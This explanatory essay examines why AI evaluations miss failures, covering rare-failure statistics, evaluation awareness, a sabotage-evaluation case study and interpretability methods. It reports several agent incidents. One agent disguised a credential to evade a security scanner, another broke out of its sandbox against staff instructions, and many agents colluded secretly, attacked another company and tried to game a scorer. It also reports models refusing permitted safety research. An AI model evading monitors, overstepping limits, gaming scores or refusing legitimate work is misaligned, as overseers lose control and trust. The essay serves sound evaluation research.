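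More broadly, the ADeLe Team argues that METR's measure predicts less with one dimension than it would with several. A model with a six-hour horizon will fail half of six-hour jobs, and a firm cannot tell from length alone whether its own six-hour job is one of them.

### What the ratings leave out

Zhou and colleagues fixed their rubrics in advance, so a difficulty that no rubric covers does not affect the forecast. For example, the coding assistant discussed earlier fails whenever an interval runs past the end of a month. Counting the days from 3 to 20 February is about as demanding as counting them from 20 February to 5 March, so GPT-4o would probably give the two problems the same ratings, and the forest would then forecast the same chance of success for both. The engineer who read through the 14 failures would predict the results more accurately.

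In the profile, a failure can also count against the wrong ability. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, but 1 in natural sciences. The model fails a question rated 4 for formal sciences and 3 for natural sciences because it lacks a fact about nature. Since the question's formal-science rating is higher, the failure counts against the model's formal-science score and doesn't affect its natural-science score.

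The choice of questions is a more serious limit for the hospital. Zhou and colleagues wanted answers that a program could grade reliably, so they left out tasks that called for long passages or had several valid answers. Both are true of writing a letter to a patient. They also tested single answers, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The real figure could be much higher if the agent notices and corrects its mistakes, but ratings of the separate steps do not show whether it will.

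ADeLe also does not measure propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring propensities, describes ADeLe's ratings as covering the "cognitive and knowledge demands" of each item. Deleting a failed test demands very little of either kind, so the ratings would correctly imply that a coding assistant can do it, but not whether it will. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales for propensities and values, but it is not obvious what a level of demand would mean on those scales. How likely an assistant is to delete a test might depend on the deadline, the wording of the instructions or whether anyone seems to be checking.

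### Prediction without causes

Zhou and colleagues say that their method allows causal explanation, because if a question demands more of some ability than a model has, the shortfall explains the failure. This gives the clinic a useful indication of where to look. But ADeLe calculates the ability from the model's record on similar questions. Saying that the model failed because its medical knowledge is below level 5 therefore partly means that it usually fails on questions like this one. The explanation doesn't show whether the facts were missing from the training data or the model had learned them but could not recall them.

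Good forecasts don't show that the 18 scales are the right ones. When Zhou and colleagues kept only six of the 19 numbers, the average AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. They also got fairly good forecasts from only three: how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess. None of these is a cognitive ability. The ADeLe Team say that the initial choice of categories matters little, as long as researchers then build predictive models and select the categories that work. That helps with forecasting, but if several lists of abilities predict about equally well, researchers can't tell from the forecasts which one, if any, matches what happens inside the model.

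This is because demands tend to occur together. Questions that need a lot of abstraction usually also need a lot of logical reasoning, so either rating can substitute for the other in a predictor. To find out which one matters, researchers would have to change one demand while holding the others constant, for example by rewriting a problem so that it needs the same logic but less medical knowledge.

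Burnell and colleagues describe an image classifier that was excellent at recognising ships and horses. It had learned to use the backgrounds and the watermarks that named each picture's source. Anyone who had seen it succeed on thousands of pictures could have predicted that it would succeed on more from the same collection, but such predictions would have started to fail for ships in unfamiliar settings with no watermark.

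## What can a large set of tests still miss?

If a classifier recognises ships by watermarks in the pictures, testing it on pictures without watermarks will reveal the problem. Other failures are harder to find. They may be very rare, or appear only under conditions that nobody tested, when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, or after hundreds of steps.

### Failures too rare to see

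Suppose a hospital has a model draft 3,000 sample letters and finds no dangerous mistake. The rate of dangerous mistakes may still be above zero. If each letter has a chance p of containing one, and the letters are independent, the chance of seeing none in n letters is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean trial satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

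p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean letters, it gives a 95% upper limit of 0.1%, or up to 1,000 dangerous mistakes in a million letters. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show that. A model that makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000 letters would pass a trial of this size about 74% of the time, and would then make about 100 such mistakes in a million letters. The hospital would need three million clean letters to lower the limit to one in a million.

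Running more benchmarks hardly helps, because n includes only the trials in which the failure could have happened. Forty benchmarks with 3,000 questions each make 120,000 trials, but if only one benchmark involves letters to patients, the upper limit on the failure rate for letters is still 0.1%.

One way around this is to get more information from each trial than a pass or a fail. A language model's answers vary, so it may refuse a dangerous request 99,999 times and comply the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text, without generating 100,000 answers.

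The riskiest requests in a small test set help to forecast the riskiest ones in a much larger set. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10^−4. With ten times as many requests, the exponent is a third smaller in size. Jones and colleagues found that this shrinkage tends to continue at a steady rate. If it does here, the riskiest of 10,000 requests would have a chance of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 a chance of about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. A developer could anticipate harmful answers even if every answer in the original test was harmless.

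Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 test requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method fits a line to only the ten riskiest requests, so the forecast depends heavily on which requests happen to be in the test set.

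*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a related method. It used 309 harmful requests, each paraphrased 25 ways, and randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 versions to the test set and the rest to a simulated deployment. A random split like this gives nearly every request in the simulated deployment a paraphrase in the test set, so the result is good evidence about new wordings of the same requests but weaker evidence about new requests.

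All of these calculations, including the rule of three, assume that the system's future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and suggest that data from a limited early release can partly correct for a mismatch, but not for later changes.

### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that two models with equal test scores often perform differently when conditions change. A training process is underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on the usual test data. Nothing in the process then favours a model that would also work under other conditions.

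If all we know is that x + y = 10, then x could be 5 or 9, and checking the sum again won't settle it. Similarly, one network can learn the shape of ships and another can learn the watermark, and both will score perfectly on more pictures from the same collection. Which network a developer ends up with may depend on the random numbers that set its starting weights.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this on a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. The copies performed about equally well on the standard test, which used photographs from the same types of camera as in training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. This second test had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the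 smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). The probabilities from two of the copies were also equally trustworthy on the camera types used in training, but clearly not on the new type. A clinic with the new type of camera could have received either copy, and the standard test would not have shown which was better for it.

A larger experiment tested 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to train them. Their accuracy on ImageNet was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A classifier's ImageNet score was little help in predicting its score on altered pictures, and its score on one kind of alteration, such as pixelation, was little help in predicting its score on another, such as blurring.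 Fifty classifiers are too few to rule out weak correlations, but a correlation near the 0.73 that Epoch AI found between typical pairs of benchmarks would have been obvious.

The two findings are compatible because Epoch AI's models differed in age, size and developer, while the 50 classifiers did not. Even with a strong general factor across the whole field, two models with the same overall score may therefore have different weaknesses.

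D'Amour and colleagues also trained five copies of BERT, an early language model. After further training to judge how similar two sentences are, the copies scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on that task but differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions. Today's leading models are far larger than BERT, and repeating the experiment on one would mean training it several times, so users normally have only one copy and don't know how others would have turned out.

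The remedy is a stress test, an evaluation designed around a particular way that use may differ from training. The clinic should test the network on photographs from its own camera. Stress tests work well for changes that somebody has thought of, and each one rules out some of the models that scored equally well on the standard test.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves well for that reason, 3,000 trials with no bad behaviour show only that bad behaviour is rare in situations that look like tests. Averaging over more such tests won't remove this error, because they all share it.

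Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a test can make a model look better or worse than it is. The model may behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks it is in a simulation where nothing is real. On a capability test, it may deliberately underperform, or use its knowledge of how tests work to cheat.

Models' written reasoning now mentions the possibility of being tested more often. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs that involved scheming. They also cite Anthropic's figures showing that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are lower bounds on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one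 without writing that down.

Li and colleagues therefore showed 12 models 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked them directly, in up to five yes-or-no questions, where each transcript came from. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, while random guessing would average 0.5. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest among the company's models. Part of Anthropic's improvement may reflect size rather than age, since its lowest score came from Haiku, its small model.

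A model may recognise a test when asked but not consider the possibility unprompted, or it may consider it without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead if they don't specify which of these abilities or behaviours was measured. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models control robots, provides some evidence on whether suspecting a test changes behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of those where it didn't. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

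This doesn't prove that the suspicion made the models more careful, because a blatant hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more cautious. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the "correct" response, but then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and did so. But if suspicion does cause caution, tests like these will make robots look safer than they are.

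### Making the test look real

The obvious response is to build tests that models can't recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tried this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research if they worked as research assistants inside an AI company.

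Souly and colleagues started with Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's actions. Without detailed guidance, the second model often produced suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. They therefore worked out how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, communicates with its model, and gave the simulation the same kind of tools and instructions.

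To check the result, they had a model summarise the tasks in their colleagues' real Claude Code sessions, then ran those tasks again in the simulation. They showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the evaluation. Most models did worse than chance. The best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

The disguise worked much less well when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Models could still tell these sessions from real ones, and their reasoning often mentioned that the situation was more sensitive than ordinary coding work. Better tools and more convincing users can't remove that clue, because it comes from the task.

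Souly and colleagues point out that the clue would not matter if the same task caused the same suspicion in real use, since the model would act with the same caution there. That defence is fair while sensitive work is unusual. But if companies start giving models such work every day, the work may stop looking like a test, and the old results would no longer apply.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But Opus 4.5 was slightly better at identifying tests when asked directly, so mentioning tests less often doesn't show that it was worse at recognising them. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also pass by sabotaging research only when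 it was confident that nobody would catch it.

In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate, such as work on making models less autonomous. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 once refused to format text for the case study itself because the research involved deception. Anecdotes like this are weak evidence, but they suggest that at least some behaviour carries over from simulation to ordinary work.

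### Harm that builds up over many steps

Many tests judge a single answer or action, but an agent that works alone for days takes thousands of actions, and harm can come from a combination of them. If an agent can take 20 different actions, a tester can check all 20 in an afternoon. But there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten actions, and some may be harmful even though every action in them is allowed.

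OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained to work on its own for very long periods, it did things that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model. In one case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to recover their private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked it. The model then disguised a login credential in several steps so that the scanner would not recognise it, and stated this purpose in its reasoning and its comments to the user. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but together the steps got around a safeguard.

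In another case, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. A ten-minute test would have given the old and new models the same result.

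OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A model that reliably obeys a rule for twenty minutes may have forgotten it by the next day, and no number of twenty-minute tests will show that. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

An even more serious case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of skill at attacking computer systems. The agents spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Redwood researcher's summary in that report (Greenblatt, 2026) says that about 1,200 agents, which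 were supposed to be working separately, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task, and they then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheating.

If the agents had succeeded, the model would have looked exceptionally skilled to anyone who saw only the score. An index that included the benchmark would have risen a little. Neither number would have shown that the agents had attacked another company, coordinated in secret or tried to deceive the scorer. The evidence was in the records of what the agents did and wrote. Most evaluations produce such records, but few readers of a results table see them.

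### What the defenders of testing can answer

Defenders of testing accept most of this. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, David Manheim lists many faults of evaluations and argues that trusting evaluations and ignoring them are both obvious mistakes. Policymakers who ignore them will still make decisions, but with no evidence. Even a bad test gives some information to people who understand what it measured, and the first measurement is usually the most valuable.

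The rule of three supports him on that last point. Before any trial, the failure rate could be anything up to 100%. The first 30 trials without a failure lower the upper limit to about 10%, and the next 2,970 lower it only to 0.1%. In absolute terms, most of the reduction comes from the first 30 trials, which a small hospital could run in a day.

Manheim wants evaluators to report exactly which version of a system they tested, with what tools and what results, and to put the results in context. He also wants companies or regulators to decide beforehand how they will respond, because information that changes nobody's decision is worthless. Full records would help most with cases like the Hugging Face attack, where the score was so different from what happened. They would not make a rare failure appear during a test. Manheim acknowledges that publishing everything also has a drawback, since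 an audit may have to keep its questions secret so that developers can't train for them.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis compares safety tests to laboratory experiments. A sound experiment may show that a drug slows the growth of two lines of lung cancer cells, but the drug may still fail on a third line or in a living animal. Likewise, a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone work out why an experiment failed. Batalis concludes that evaluators should say which claims their evidence supports and run further tests where they are relying on inference. This advice is good protection against underspecification because it prompts a clinic to ask whether anyone tested the network on its camera, but it helps less when nobody has thought of the relevant difference.

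Monitoring after release can catch failures that nobody thought to test for. It covers the inputs a system actually receives, which are the ones that matter, and there are enough of them for rare failures to occur. After its incidents, OpenAI built a monitor that follows a model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. It also turned the failures into new tests, and found that models that improved on those tests behaved more safely in use. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following several weeks.

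These results are encouraging for long sequences, but OpenAI was checking its own safeguards on a small set of situations it already knew about. Rare failures are harder to monitor. Suppose a system fails 1,000 times in a million uses, and a monitor catches 95% of the failures but also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal uses. It will catch 950 failures, miss 50, and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in eleven will be genuine, and people who see that many false alarms may stop checking carefully. OpenAI says it designed its first version to be cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

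Monitoring also reduces the problem of evaluation awareness, because it covers the model's behaviour in real use. But a model that recognises monitoring could adapt to it too, like the model that disguised a credential from a scanner. Monitoring also can't find a failure until it has begun. A hospital can correct a badly worded letter and improve the next one, but if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, even one success may do too much harm. For that risk, a developer needs strong evidence before release, when it can only try the model in tests.

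## What does looking inside the model add?

Before release, a model's developer has all of its weights and can record every number it computes while producing an answer. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour. It uses the weights and recorded computations to look for causes, which test scores don't record.

### Same behaviour, different causes

*Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, much as the ship classifier relied on watermarks. Its score did not show this, but researchers discovered it using a technique for explaining the classifier's decisions.

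*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument that scores can't explain models' behaviour, because two models can behave the same way although one reasons soundly and the other relies on a brittle shortcut. Even a test that no model had seen in training, with a perfect answer key, would record only which answers were right.

One of their examples is translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a choice of gender. "El doctor" is a valid translation, so a grader would mark it correct whether the model chose the masculine because it is the default in Spanish or because it associates doctors with men.

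The causes of a model's answers matter to a user because nobody can test every input. Those causes determine how the model will behave on untested inputs and which repair would work, as with the coding assistant's date errors. If two models gave the same answers to every possible input, a user would have no reason to care how they produced them.

The argument is weaker against behavioural experiments, in which a tester changes one thing and sees what happens. The engineer with the faulty coding assistant can remove its date tool and rerun the tasks. If the errors disappear, the tool probably caused them.

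Even so, such experiments can show that a shortcut exists without showing that a model uses it. In one common task, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models could get the answer right from only one of the sentences, so the datasets contained clues unrelated to logic. Yet Lee and colleagues cite later work in which models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on those clues. Researchers may have to change something inside a particular model to find out what it relies on.

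### Finding a cause and changing it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activation vector, which later layers use and add to. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Researchers call these directions features. Moving a vector in the "rugby" direction makes the model behave more as if rugby were relevant.

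Suppose the coding assistant answers that there are 15 days from 20 February to 5 March 2028, when there are 14. The engineer suspects that the model treats every month as having 30 days. She looks for a "thirty" feature and finds that it is active while the model works out the answer. This doesn't show that the feature causes the error, because it might be active for any question about months. So she replaces it with "twenty-nine" and changes nothing else. If she is right, the answer should change to 14. The unmodified model should also give correct answers for intervals that run past the end of April, because April has 30 days.

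Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a real experiment of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first needed a way to find features. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is a token's activation vector at that layer, and h_final is the last layer's vector for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a tiny change in h would shift h_final. They averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts to capture what a vector generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect in one text. The model has a fixed step that turns last-layer vectors into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Combining that step with the averaged derivative, J, gives one direction for each token, such as "Soccer" or "Rugby". They call this tool the Jacobian lens,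 or J-lens.

They then asked the model to think of a sport and name it in one word. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer" strongly, and the model did answer "Soccer". To test whether this was the cause, they swapped the amounts of Soccer and Rugby in the vectors:

h_new = h + (r − s)v_soccer + (s − r)v_rugby

The two v's are the lens directions, and s and r are the amounts of each in h. If s is 5 and r is 1, the swap subtracts 4 units of Soccer, adds 4 units of Rugby, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

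Gurnee and colleagues repeated this for 14 categories, including countries and animals, each time swapping in an item outside the model's ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the new item rose into the top five.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because they had chosen the lens directions for their tendency to make the model say particular words. For a harder test, they started with the model's fuller representation of each concept. To get it, they asked the model to "Tell me about" the concept, recorded the activation vector just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a part that 16 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder, scaled both to the same size, and ran the swaps again.

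| What they swapped | New item reached the top five |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept that lens directions reproduce | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The reproducible part typically made up only 6–7% of the concept's variance, yet it had nearly all the effect. The remainder's 5% effect might have arisen because later layers recognised the concept from it and wrote the concept back into the lens directions. When Gurnee and colleagues held those directions at their original values, this effect fell to zero.

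### Ruling out a simpler explanation

The swap might still only push the model towards saying a particular word. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists, describe better evidence in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then answered "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language, and "Franc" when asked for the country's currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. A push towards the word "French" would not obviously produce this pattern.

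Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a subtler alternative in the same collection. Take the sentence "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the model works in two steps, it identifies France and then uses France to find Paris, so swapping France for another country should change the capital. But the directions for France and Paris might overlap, so that changing one partly changes the other. In that case, swapping Paris directly should work about as well as swapping France. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate fact worked significantly better than swapping the answer, in the layers where this should happen if the model works in two steps. Nanda takes this as evidence against the overlap explanation.

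His own team tried to replicate the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He considers the core claims confirmed, but swaps in the "think of a sport" experiment had only a weak effect. In questions like the champagne one, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, so those results don't show two-step reasoning in Qwen. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. Experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed to replicate, which he thinks could be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

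### Explanations that stop working

An internal explanation can pass such tests and still fail on other inputs. Lee and colleagues discuss this for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given input, and can approximately rebuild the vector from that list. Researchers name each number based on the texts that make it non-zero, using labels such as "gender" or "refusal".

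In one cited case, researchers used text in chat format to identify a feature linked to the model refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text. This may be partly a limitation of the tool, because the features an autoencoder finds depend on the text used to train it. Whatever the cause, a safety team using the feature as an alarm might find that it doesn't work when the model is reading a web page.

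A feature may also have the wrong name. Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron (a single unit in the network) is active for all of them and causes the model to choose "el", the masculine Spanish word for "the". The neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "man", which would not. Sentences like those in the training data can't show which, so a researcher would need to test the model on a female doctor or a male nurse.

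Lee and colleagues therefore want interpretability claims to meet three standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning a test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism when the inputs vary. And it should predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They rate four families of methods and find that none clearly meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, fail on reproducibility, and maps of which words a model attends to fail all three. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and several are only "maybe".

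The methods can still be useful. Lee and colleagues describe a model that assessed knee arthritis from X-rays and had to describe each X-ray using concepts chosen by medical experts. Its results improved significantly when experts corrected it. But someone has to choose the concepts, and a list made for knees will not help with lungs. Biecek and Samek add that people can manipulate explanations. Subtle changes to a picture of a bird made one supposedly interpretable classifier explain its decision by pointing to parts of cars.

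### Neuroscience and the microprocessor

Interpretability produces many partial findings, such as a refusal feature in one model and a gender feature in another. Newell doubted that psychology's findings would ever add up, and the same doubt applies to interpretability. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested a similar worry about neuroscience by applying its standard methods to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely.

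Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors. Other researchers had photographed the chip, worked out its entire wiring and built a simulation accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation let Jonas and Kording record every transistor at every moment and remove any of them.

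They also knew what a good answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers, and then moves on to the next. The parts that perform these steps consist of simpler circuits, which consist of transistors.

One of their methods was to remove each transistor in turn and see whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. These 385 transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one game needed at start-up and another did not, but a researcher who saw only the test results might wrongly conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

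Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but those transistors had no direct role in setting it. A test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor holds the results of calculations, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

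Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, much as factor analysis reduces test scores to a few abilities. Some of the patterns matched the processor's clock, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These discoveries were real, but someone who knew only them would not know that the processor carries out instructions. The complete wiring diagram was enough to build a perfect copy, but it did not explain the processor either.

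Developers have the same kind of access to a language model, so access alone should not reassure anyone. But Jonas and Kording studied the processor only while it was starting up three games, and they acknowledge that removing transistors would have been more informative if it had been repeating a single operation. Researchers who study language models can choose inputs freely and can swap features instead of deleting them. Swapping is a more demanding test because an explanation has to predict the specific new answer, such as "Rugby" in the soccer experiment, and not just that something will break, as with a deleted transistor.

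In another way, language models are harder to analyze than the processor, which engineers designed in modules with definite functions. Nobody designed a language model's mechanisms, and they may not form such a tidy hierarchy. There is also no engineer's diagram to check the results against.

### What the unexplained part can hide

Explaining one behaviour is much easier than ruling one out. To be sure that a model will never deceive its users, a developer would have to know that nothing in the unexplained part of the model could make it do so. Suppose a team understands 99.9% of a model with 100 billion weights. That leaves 100 million weights, nearly as many as in the smaller version of BERT, an early language model. These are more than enough to encode a rule that the model follows only when its input contains a certain phrase. The parts the team understands may also combine in ways it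 did not expect.

A high percentage of explained variance can be misleading, because a small share of a model's activity may have most of the effect. In the concept-swapping experiment, the part with nearly all the influence on the model's answer made up 6–7% of the variance. An explanation of only the other 93–94% could reconstruct most of each vector but miss nearly everything that influenced the answer.

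Nanda does not expect the J-lens to flag everything important, and he expects many false alarms. He adds that hardly any existing interpretability technique could meet a higher standard. He considers the lens more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, which can be valuable to an investigator who has run out of ideas. In one case, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model search results they had made up. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", which suggested that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to slip it hidden instructions. Nanda says he would not have thought of that explanation.

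The lens may also help with evaluation awareness. In a test that gave a model a chance to commit blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" even when the model did not write that it suspected a test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these features, the model sometimes revealed harmful tendencies that the ordinary test had missed, which is evidence that more tests of the same kind could not supply.

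Nanda is less sure about the suppression experiment. Suppressing the feature for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word, and whether a model writes about being tested affects what it does next. The behaviour might therefore have changed because the model stopped writing about a test, not because it stopped suspecting one. He still thinks there is probably some real effect, because the model didn't blackmail anyone even in the original runs where it did not mention a test. If the lens detected evaluation awareness in a model that did not mention being tested, he would be moderately more confident that the model was aware.

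### Does a shared workspace describe the whole model?

Most interpretability findings concern one feature or one behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues also make a claim about how the whole model is organised. They borrow it from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately, while a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, contrasts posture, which the brain adjusts without our noticing, with a plan about where to shop, which we can describe, change and reason with.

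Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens directions form a similar workspace, which they call the J-space. In one experiment, they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Midway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, although neither number appeared in the text. When they suppressed the contents of the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

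This is closer to what Newell wanted than a list of features, because it places the features in a larger process. It also predicts results on tasks nobody has tried. Suppressing the workspace should harm performance on tasks that need several steps of reasoning but barely affect routine ones.

But the workspace is a small part of the model. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in an activation vector, and some of what lies outside it affects behaviour. In one experiment, the model read the same passage after two different prompts. "Past" appeared in its J-space while it read if it had been asked when the events took place, but never appeared if it had been asked only to continue the text. It still correctly continued in the past tense, so it was using information about tense that the lens did not detect.

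The lens also finds only concepts that match a single token, so it can miss ideas that take several words to express. It detects results without showing how the model obtained them, which Nanda compares to knowing a program's variables but not its algorithm. In the arithmetic example, the lens shows that the model reached nine and then seven, but not how it squared three or subtracted two.

To describe the whole model, an account like this would have to cover the processing outside the workspace and explain how information gets in and out. It would have to hold for models from other developers, and the Qwen results are encouraging but incomplete evidence that it does. It should also improve predictions. To test this, researchers could choose new tasks in advance, forecast a model's failures on them from its test results alone, and then forecast them again with access to its internal activity.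 If the second forecasts were no better, the account might still be true, but it would do little to help a hospital decide whether to trust the model.

Finally, looking inside the model would have to work for long tasks as well as single answers. The J-lens shows what is active at one token, but the agent that disguised a login credential did so over several steps. Even with a description of the workspace at each step, researchers would still need to explain how one step led to the next.

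### Testing the developer's understanding

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) proposes evaluating how well developers understand their models. He worries about models that deliberately deceive their testers. Catching such a model means outwitting a capable opponent, which may be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive. He would therefore ask developers to show that they understand what sort of model they have and why their training produced it. The more capable the model is on ordinary tests, the more understanding they would have to show. He would also keep behavioural tests, since they can catch many failures and might reveal the first deceptive model for researchers to study.

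Nobody knows how to grade understanding. Hubinger wants a standard that does not depend on any one method and is strict enough to catch dangerous failures, but he finds no existing technique adequate. One candidate, causal scrubbing, tests an explanation by scrambling the parts of a model that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the model's behaviour stays the same. But an explanation that treats every part as relevant leaves nothing to scramble, so it passes without explaining anything. A commenter replied that Redwood Research was experimenting with a penalty for larger explanations. Holtzman and colleagues' penalty for longer rules serves the same purpose.

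Another candidate standard is to have developers predict how their model will behave in new situations. Hubinger objects that they could do this by training a similar model and observing its behaviour, which would leave them with two models they didn't understand. Good predictions on ordinary tasks also wouldn't show that developers could foresee a rare and deliberate betrayal. In a follow-up comment, he says a standard should cover the worst case rather than the average one, because otherwise it has the same weakness as the behavioural tests it is meant to supplement.

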